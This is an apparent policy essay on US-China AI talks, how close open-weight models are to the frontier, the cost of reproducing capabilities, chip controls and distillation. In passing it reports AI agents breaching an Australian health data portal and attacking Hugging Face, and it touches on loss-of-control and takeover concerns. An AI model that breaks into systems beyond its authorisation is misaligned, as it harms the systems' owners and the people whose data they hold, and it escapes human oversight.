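The US and Chinese governments are discussing AI, but on a much smaller scale than a joint project. In 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which is a concern about misuse.

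China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade talks, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that at a summit in Washington later that week, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

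The channel is mainly relevant to loss of control. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that it might be used when an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. Australia has already reported a similar case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Triolo thought each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Even then, a government can only warn of incidents it knows about, and in July even OpenAI was slow to recognise an attack by its own agents.

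Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips.

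*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. Shared tests could one day help inspectors, if both sides came to trust them. But neither government has publicly offered to limit its training runs or admit the other's inspectors. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought even the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

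## How far have open-weight models spread, and how close are they to the best closed models?

People who think centralisation comes too late usually point to open-weight models that are already public. As of late November 2026, the most capable of these appears to be Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its developer, the Beijing company Moonshot AI, put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

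### The leading open-weight models

These are the main open-weight releases of the second half of 2026. A dash marks a size without a reliable public figure.

| Model | Developer | Country | Weights available | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 4 November | 2.8 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 27 July | about 2.8 trillion |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | September | – |
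| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | China | by September | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 10 September, updated in October | 552 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | France | late October | 1 trillion |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | United States | by 20 October | 501 billion |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | United States | 15 July | 975 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Nvidia | United States | by 20 October | 120 billion |

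According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Brand and Lambert (2026) write in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 likewise reuses the previous version's base models and adds a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A developer can therefore improve an open model considerably within months without paying for pre-training again.

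DeepSeek's flagship was V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, until September, when the company began sending all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash, which is about a third of the size. DeepSeek claims that the smaller model did better in tests by several parties. However, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, notes that DeepSeek hasn't published the results.

Mistral kept its promise to release the weights of Mistral Large 4. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 29 October that Mistral had offered a preview in early October, trained the model for three more weeks and then published it. Mistral called it the best open-weight model for coding, but it may not have held that position for long, because Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out six days later.

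American companies still publish weights, but their models are weaker. Brand and Lambert say Beam 1.0 is the strongest American open model with a permissive licence, but not the smartest open model available. Thinking Machines Lab launched a successor to Inkling on 5 November without publishing its weights. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company planned to publish them the following week, once outsiders had finished testing the model's safety.

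### How many months behind are they?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in general capability. Epoch combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score and measures the lag on that score.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models. The estimate covered only cyber tasks.

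In September, an American AI company reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In a report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), the committees' chairmen cite this finding and conclude that nobody can now assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Five months isn't much less than six, and it is within the British range. It may matter more that anyone could download Zhipu's model, while Mythos Preview was never generally available.

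How many months a gap in scores represents depends on how fast closed models are improving. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, the best closed models scored 53 on 7 September 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 raised the top score to 58 later that month. Xiaomi gave a score of 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which Brand and Lambert still ranked first among open models on this index in October. MiMo was about 7 points behind the best closed models in early September and about 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 at the end of the month. A 12-point gap would be a lag of four months if closed models had been gaining 3 points a month, or a year if they had been gaining 1 point a month.

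The lag also changes suddenly because companies release models one at a time. Suppose that closed models reached a score of 40 at the start of September and 50 at the start of January. On 30 April the best open-weight model scores 40, so it is eight months behind. The next day a new open-weight model scores 50, and the lag drops to four months. An estimate of the lag can therefore depend a good deal on whether researchers measured it just before or just after a release.

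Estimates of the lag also differ because they count from different dates. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July was an OpenAI model that had not yet been released, so a lag counted from its release would leave out the time when only OpenAI had it. Open-weight developers also have their models for a while before anyone can download them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* dates Kimi K3's launch to 16 July and the upload of its weights to 27 July. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before publishing the weights.

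All these estimates compare the best open model with the best closed one. Most people who run open-weight models use smaller or older ones, which are further behind.

### What benchmark scores can miss

Moonshot claims that Kimi K3.1 Pro "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models". Its own results support this on some tests and contradict it on others. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, reproduced the company's full table, which also has scores for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A selection:

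| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best of the three closed models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 75.5 | 74.2 (Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | 65.7 | 66.4 (Opus 5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions), with tools | 70.0 | 67.7 (Opus 5.5) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 51.1 | 59.8 (Opus 5.5) |
| Program Bench (programming) | 31.5 | 65.0 (Opus 5.5) |
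| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific tasks) | 38.1 | 68.1 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ExploitGym (exploiting software weaknesses) | 20.7 | 42.4 (GPT-6 Astra) |

The gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the benchmark and on whether the models can use tools. Open-weight models appear to have caught up on DeepSWE, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 77.0 there, scored only 15.7 on Terminal-Bench-Science. On one exam, Kimi leads with tools but trails by almost 9 points without them.

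Developers can also train a model on problems like those in a well-known benchmark, which raises its score by more than its usefulness. This is a problem with closed models too. Artificial Analysis recently rebuilt its index so that developers can't train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Scores from before and after this change aren't comparable.

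Agent Arena, which ranks AI models by how they perform as agents in people's real work, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models but only 13th overall. It estimates how much better or worse than average each model performs, using signs such as users confirming that a task is finished, users complaining or correcting the agent, and commands failing. After more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro was 5.1 percent better than average, up from 0.9 percent for the older K3. This suggests that the improvement from K3 was real, but also that the benchmarks on which Kimi beats every closed model overstate how strong it is in everyday use.

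Kimi's cyber scores have the opposite problem. Metro Libre reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training to limit misuse. On one of Moonshot's internal tests, the released model solved 81 percent of the problems and an unrestricted version solved 90.5 percent. So part of the lag in cyber skills was deliberate, and a less cautious developer might not hold its model back. But Moonshot's restraint doesn't explain the whole gap, since GLM-5.3 scored only 15.0 on ExploitGym.

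### How much do people use them?

Downloads are the oldest measure of use. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) examines downloads from Hugging Face. The Decoder reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of these downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 percent. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen models overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) puts Qwen's total at more than a billion downloads by August 2026.

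The number of times a model is downloaded can be much higher or lower than the number of people who use it. A company's servers may download the same model every time they start up, and a programmer may download a model and never use it. But one download can be enough to run a service with millions of customers.

Another measure is how many new models people build from an existing one. In *Two Loops*, a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen in March 2026. Five months later, the Takshashila Institution put the number at more than 200,000. Many of these are probably small experiments.

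Traffic figures are better evidence of actual use. Most come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many AI models and counts the tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to the Takshashila Institution, one study of 100 trillion tokens found that Chinese open models' share of OpenRouter's worldwide traffic rose from 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent a year later. In August 2026, 60 percent of the tokens in American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to the congressional report cited in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026).

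But OpenRouter's customers aren't typical. The service is most useful to people who want to compare models or switch to whichever is cheapest. A bank that uses only Claude can buy access from Anthropic without going through OpenRouter. This may explain why open-weight models have 60 percent of American traffic on OpenRouter while, in the World Economic Forum's figures, three providers dominate American businesses' API use. Router data also miss everyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines, so the congressional report warns that they could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. The data could just as well overstate the open-weight share of all AI use, since they miss customers who buy directly from closed developers.

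Counting tokens also gives cheap models more weight than counting money does. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* compares DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.8, at $25. A company that spent $100 on each would get about 357 million tokens from DeepSeek and 4 million from Claude, so DeepSeek would account for 99 percent of its tokens but half of its spending. Similarly, open-weight models had a much larger share of the text than of the spending in Vercel's figures.

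The two House committees looked at individual companies. They began their investigation in April 2026 and published the report on 20 November. It finds that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. The committees collected documents and held briefings with three companies:

- Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Sinolytics adds that Airbnb told CNBC its use of Chinese models was "limited" and that its AI ran mainly on American ones.
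- DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and was running several families of Chinese models. It told the committees that it treats everything these models produce as untrusted.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It now plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports.

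Three companies are too few to show how common this is, and they differ greatly in how much they depend on Chinese models. The committees' chairmen also have a reason to emphasise how far these models have spread, because they want to ban them from federal systems. But the Cursor example supports their point that use is hard to track, because a programmer who used Cursor's model might not have known that a Chinese company had trained the base model.

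Low cost is a large part of the attraction. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to the report, though Uren notes that it includes no estimate of what companies spend when they run open-weight models themselves.

### Downloading a model and running it

Almost anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few people own the hardware to run it. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, so they fit on an ordinary external drive. But to run the model at a useful speed, the weights have to be in the memory of AI accelerators, the specialised chips used in data centres.

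An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 1,400 gigabytes of weights need at least 18 of these chips. At the more common two bytes per weight, they would take up 5.6 terabytes and need at least 70 chips.

The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. A server often holds eight H100s, so someone running Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits would probably use three servers, or 24 chips. The chips alone would cost about $750,000 at 2025 prices. MIRI's draft treaty would allow 16 chips outside monitored facilities, which is slightly too few for this model.

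Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, greatly reduces computation, but all the weights must still be stored because the next token may need different ones. Someone with fewer chips could keep most of the weights in a server's ordinary memory and move them to the chips as needed, but the model would answer much more slowly.

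A good consumer graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 59 of them just to hold Kimi's weights at 4 bits. One card could run a model with 27 billion weights, which takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits and leaves room for working memory. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super, with 120 billion weights, takes up about 60 gigabytes, and Brand and Lambert think a powerful laptop can run it.

People who can't afford to buy 24 chips can rent them. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, 24 cost $72 an hour, which a small company or a determined individual could afford. Letting another company host the model is cheaper still. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and other companies can offer the same model. But a hosting company can see who its customers are and refuse to serve them, much as the developer of a closed model can.

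Running a capable model is also getting cheaper. DeepSeek replaced its flagship with a model a third of the size that also needs less working memory. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the model keeps 890 bytes in a chip's fast memory for each token of text, about 1/437 of what DeepSeek's first model needed in 2023. A million tokens therefore take less than 1 gigabyte, compared with about 389 gigabytes at the 2023 rate. A capability that needs a row of servers this year may fit on a single machine in a few years, which is particularly important for a policy that targets a fixed level of capability.

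### How few developers supply the strongest models

There are hundreds of thousands of open-weight models, but very few companies train the most capable ones. In September 2026 the four leading open-weight developers on Artificial Analysis's index were Xiaomi, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek, all Chinese. Mistral is the main European competitor. The Takshashila Institution found that Meta, Google and Nvidia still publish weights but lag behind the Chinese developers in coding, agentic tasks and general intelligence tests.

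Open-weight models come from fewer independent sources than the number of model names suggests. Cursor's model was built on Kimi, and more than 200,000 others were built on Qwen. Brand and Lambert say that even Nvidia's Nemotron models have relied heavily on DeepSeek's models in training. If the few companies that pre-train large models stopped publishing them, people could keep improving existing models for some time but would have no new base models to build on.

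Some of these companies already keep their best models closed. Alibaba's models are the most downloaded of any company's, but it hasn't released the weights of its largest, Qwen4-Max. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model has 2.4 trillion weights and launched in November 2026. Stan contrasts the closed release with earlier Qwen flagships, but the change is smaller than it sounds, because Alibaba had also kept earlier models with the Max name closed.

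Others publish their weights but attach conditions. A company that sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. DeepSeek's licence for V4.1 Flash has no such terms.

Chinese companies may not keep releasing open-weight models so freely. According to the congressional report, they are making heavy losses and receive state funding and subsidised compute. The report also cites reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works for OpenAI, was surprised that the Chinese government still allowed the release of an open-weight model as capable as Kimi K3.

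Meta's switch from Llama to the closed Muse Spark shows that a leading supplier of open-weight models may stop publishing them. The switch came seven months after Llama stopped being the most downloaded model family. It was a partial retreat, since Meta has promised to publish Spark's weights too. But for several months Meta had no open-weight version of its best model, and programmers who wanted an open-weight model near the frontier had to turn mostly to Chinese companies.

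## If open-weight models are already out, can centralising still contain anything?

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* quotes a slogan that defenders of open-weight models use: "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". As an argument against centralising, this needs four claims:

1. Capable open-weight models are public, and nobody can take them back.
2. These models already have the dangerous capabilities that people hope to contain by centralising.
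3. Any dangerous capability they lack will soon be public too, because someone will publish a better model whatever one country or alliance decides.
4. Even if everyone stopped publishing, training would soon be cheap enough for many people to build the same thing themselves.

If all four claims are true, centralising AI development contains nothing. The first is entirely true. How true the other three are depends on which capability someone wants to contain and for how long.

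### The models people already have

Governments can't recall open-weight models that have already been released, and banning their use would achieve little. In a July statement, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that barring American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Governments can prevent the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successor without recalling K3.1 Pro itself. If the relevant governments agreed that no developer may publish anything more capable, every existing copy would go on working, and anything dangerous that K3.1 Pro can do would remain available for good. The agreement could still keep other abilities private. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scores about twice as high as K3.1 Pro at exploiting software weaknesses. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* likewise argues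 that a single release could have a large marginal risk if the model brings a new ability, such as designing biological weapons.

Public models can also improve after release, because anyone with enough compute and skill can post-train them further, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner considers the possibility that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes existing public models much better at hacking. So halting new releases would slow the growth of public capabilities but not stop it.

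Governments may also wait too long to ban open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten expects them to tolerate these models until criminals use one to kill someone or do billions of dollars of damage, and then to ban them in a panic. By then it would be too late to recall the model the criminals used. Astral Codex Ten hopes that a model that makes a bioterrorist twice as effective will appear well before one that makes a bioterrorist a thousand times as effective, so that a ban prompted by the first would still stop the second. It concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no attempted attack in the time between the two.

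### Containing the newest systems, or containing an old capability

Toner's essay replies to a plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) to keep AI that could help build weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and small rogue states. Each of the plan's three parts copies a measure that governments already use against nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

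Compute security means treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that identified each chip and its recipient, inspectors would check that the chips were still where they should be, and chips could be designed to shut down in the wrong country. Information security means protecting weights against terrorists and against employees who might release them on principle. Hendrycks and colleagues think it's implausible to protect weights against a superpower, and their plan doesn't attempt it. They also want countries to agree never to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. AI security, the last pillar, covers safeguards in models that the public can use and identity checks on customers who want access to dangerous biology capabilities.

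Hendrycks and colleagues would leave several developers in place rather than centralise development, and they prefer legal liability to licensing. But a single project meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists would need much the same measures, so Toner's criticism applies to both approaches.

Toner accepts that AI may soon help terrorists and that even one successful attack could be catastrophic. But she objects that the plan treats a fixed capability as if it were the frontier. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, so few organisations can afford it and a government can watch them, but the cost of reproducing any particular capability falls steeply once someone has achieved it. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

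She asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had worked this way, with the uranium needed for a bomb falling every year. At first, inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they'd have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Each year the inspections would become more intrusive and stop fewer people.

Toner would instead use the adaptation buffer, the period before a capability becomes widely available, to prepare society's defences. Forecasting a dangerous capability earlier or delaying its spread makes the buffer longer. She therefore supports the present arrangement, in which developers keep the newest models private and comparable open ones follow after a lag. But she rejects the idea of containing a capability indefinitely.

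Hendrycks and colleagues don't quite hold that idea, although Toner attributes it to them. They write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution to malicious use", but that it gives governments valuable time to protect infrastructure and stockpile equipment. Toner's own view is close to this, but she disagrees with them about how much control to accept for the sake of that time, and whether tracking chips would help. She doubts that chips with built-in controls would stop terrorists, though she thinks they might one day help verify an agreement between the US and China.

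Toner acknowledges that her argument doesn't apply to policies that target the frontier, or to loss of control. She writes that export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for reducing the number of organisations that can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work for loss of control, because people have a lot of experience of adapting to criminals with new tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. She also acknowledges that the buffer might be too short even for misuse, particularly if several new threats arrived together.

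She also suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation worry more about AI takeover than about terrorists, but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. Their listeners then hear a call for permanent surveillance, when many of these advocates want a delay of a year or two.

### How fast a capability becomes cheap

Suppose the first model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million to train. If the cost of reproducing that capability falls by a factor of *r* every year, it reaches $1 million after log(100)/log(*r*) years. That time depends on *r*, and published estimates of *r* differ widely.

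The lowest estimate in common use, about 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a formula to the performance of language models and treated each year of better methods as equivalent to having a larger model and more data. According to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the 2024 paper's data end in 2023 and concern mainly pre-training, so they largely exclude later reasoning models.

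A newer estimate, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers, is about 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score, *C*, and relates it to training compute, *F*, with the equation *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*. Here *k* measures how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. With *k* set at 0.168, a developer using compute alone would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much to match a year's rise in *b*. But this value of *k* is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models. The first generation alone gives a rate of 5, the second 4 and the third 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

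A MIRI researcher used a simpler method and estimated faster declines in the compute needed to reach a given capability. For each capability level, the researcher fitted a trend line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute up to that point. The median trend was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average across levels was 60-fold. The researcher forecast a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

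| Yearly fall in cost | Years to $10 million | Years to $1 million | Years to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The years in the $1 million column also apply to a legal limit on compute. If a capability first takes 10²⁶ operations, developers could reproduce it within the 10²⁴ limit of MIRI's draft treaty 1.1 to 4.2 years later, unless the limit came down or the research stopped.

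No single row is very reliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says that trend lines like MIRI's are often based on a handful of models and have occasionally implied absurd rates, such as 30,000 times a year. It gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. At the best-guess rate, the cost falls to $1 million after two years. Across the 80 percent range, this takes between 1.2 and 6.6 years.

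The sum also leaves out falling chip prices, because these rates measure the amount of computing, not its price. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. With that added, the slowest case falls from 4.2 years to 3.4. Distillation can save much more, but Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded distilled models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute.

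Other omissions make the calculation too alarming. Much of the measured progress seems to come from better data, which companies spend billions of dollars on and don't generally share, so an outsider with $1 million for chips might still lack the data they need. They would also have to pay for staff and failed experiments. Some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6 times as efficient as an older design in a very small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Someone trying to reproduce a capability on a small budget may therefore gain less than the average rate suggests.

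Developers also train models to do well on benchmarks, so a cheap model with the same score as an expensive one may be less useful in practice, including to a terrorist.

But a terrorist group wouldn't need to train anything if somebody else published the weights. At a training cost of $10 million, hundreds of companies and universities could afford to reproduce the capability, and after a single release anyone could get it for free. How long containment lasts depends mainly on when the first developer willing to publish can afford the training. Today's leading open-weight developers already train models with trillions of weights, so they may be able to afford it within months.

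### Chip controls

A developer needs chips to train a new model even if it gives the model away, so chip controls could limit the supply of new open-weight models. Anthropic argues in its statement that Chinese developers can't overtake American ones without American chips, because China makes too few advanced chips of its own. It adds that denying China those chips would also hamper models "out of reach of US law". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, but its point about how many chips China makes doesn't depend on its motives.

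Until recently the controls had a large gap: a Chinese company couldn't import the restricted chips, but it could rent the same chips in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The US Commerce Department moved to close this gap in November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers customers that train models on a Chinese company's behalf (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Data centres that already provide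 access above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

A company with 750 H100s, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about five months to perform the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Scher and colleagues attribute to DeepSeek-R1, and more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The threshold is therefore low enough to greatly restrict frontier training, but a company could stay below it and still reproduce an older model. If the compute needed for a capability fell sixfold a year, then two years after someone first reached it with 10²⁶ operations, the same 750 chips could reproduce it in under four months.

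A developer might try to stay under the limit by spreading one training run over many small sites. To prevent this, the rule adds together data centres that share workloads or otherwise operate as one. But a supplier may know about only one of the sites. Commerce has partly dealt with this by not letting a supplier simply plead ignorance when a customer won't answer its questions.

Splitting a run between sites is also technically harder, because the chips have to keep exchanging results and connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a building. Developers can make the sites exchange results less often, usually with some loss of efficiency. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Under that limit, a month-long run of 10²⁴ operations would need about 63 groups of chips, and one of 10²⁶ would need more than 6,000. It is hard to see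 how anyone could coordinate 6,000 secret sites, but 63 is more plausible, and if training efficiency improved sixfold a year, the smaller run would need only two groups after two years. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that connect only to others on an approved list, which would make splitting harder, but they present such features as a supplement to export controls and don't expect them to achieve perfect security.

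Smuggling is the more familiar way round the controls. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Anthropic calls the smuggling of chips to China "rampant". One suspected case can't establish how many chips get through, but the Commerce Department evidently takes the problem seriously. Its new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because it considers buyers there more likely than usual to pass chips on.

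The new rule may not survive in its present form, because a company could argue that it exceeds the department's authority. The department used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations. It had also pressed Congress for a law on remote access, which suggests it thought it needed one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the department's authority.

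The rule also doesn't affect some developers of open-weight models, such as Mistral in France and Reflection in the United States. It formally cancelled President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing but which nobody ever enforced. Just Security notes that even the Diffusion Rule controlled the weights of closed models but exempted open ones. Meanwhile, China is developing its own chips. American controls can delay and weaken Chinese open-weight models, at least while Chinese factories lag behind, but they can't stop China from publishing the models it trains.

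### Distillation

If open-weight developers get much of their progress by copying closed models, closed developers could slow them down by cutting off the supply of outputs. Anthropic has claimed several times in 2026 that Chinese companies were doing this on an enormous scale:

- In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
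- In June, it told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, through almost 25,000 accounts. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026) quotes the letter, which calls this the largest known attack of its kind on the company.
- In a later report, it claimed that Moonshot had generated another 23 million exchanges between May and July. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Moonshot had allegedly forwarded requests from its own customers to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's and trained its models on them. The report also accused Xiaomi and Zhipu of similar practices.

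Anthropic has now accused all four leading open-weight developers. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* adds that the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3.

China's commerce ministry has said that American claims of industrial distillation have no "factual or legal" basis, and it threatened countermeasures if the US tried to hold Chinese AI companies back. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" after climbing it. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method and uses it on its own models, but it objects to false accounts and broken terms of service. Some people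 will find this complaint hard to sympathise with, since music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on their lyrics without permission.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models depend on Claude, which is the important question for containment. The counts are Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't examine its logs. Even if the counts are accurate, Moonshot might have built a model nearly as good from other data. Anthropic claims only that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If that's right, stopping distillation would lengthen their lag without ending the supply of open-weight models.

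Stopping distillation also looks difficult. Anthropic publicised the practice in February and says two larger campaigns followed. The accounts in the Alibaba case each averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might generate. A developer can also buy transcripts from someone else, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. And nobody can cut off distillation from a model whose weights are public.

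A centralised project could prevent distillation more reliably than Anthropic can, but only by selling its best models to a few vetted customers or not selling them at all. That would remove wide access to models close to the best, which is one of the main safeguards against concentrated power. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would be least dangerous if private companies competed to sell its models, but that would leave plenty of outputs to copy.

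### Could the publishers stop publishing?

Fewer new open-weight models would also be released if the few companies that train the strongest ones kept them private, whether by choice or because their governments required it. The evidence from China is mixed. Alibaba holds back its largest models and Beijing has reportedly considered limits, but Moonshot published a model near the frontier as recently as November.

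The claim that someone will always publish is therefore a prediction about what a small number of companies and governments will do. It is a good prediction if the United States acts alone. American restrictions would stop Reflection and Nvidia but not Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi or Zhipu, and programmers would download Chinese models, as many already do. If the United States and China both objected to publication above some level of capability, Mistral would be the main remaining supplier near that level, and France might be open to persuasion. Anthropic thinks limited cooperation with China on AI and biological weapons may be possible because both countries would be among the victims of an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues hope for an agreement on expert-level virology for the same reason.

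Such an agreement would not require centralised development. One employee could undo it by leaking the weights, and it would have to cover more developers every year as training became cheaper.

### What remains of the objection

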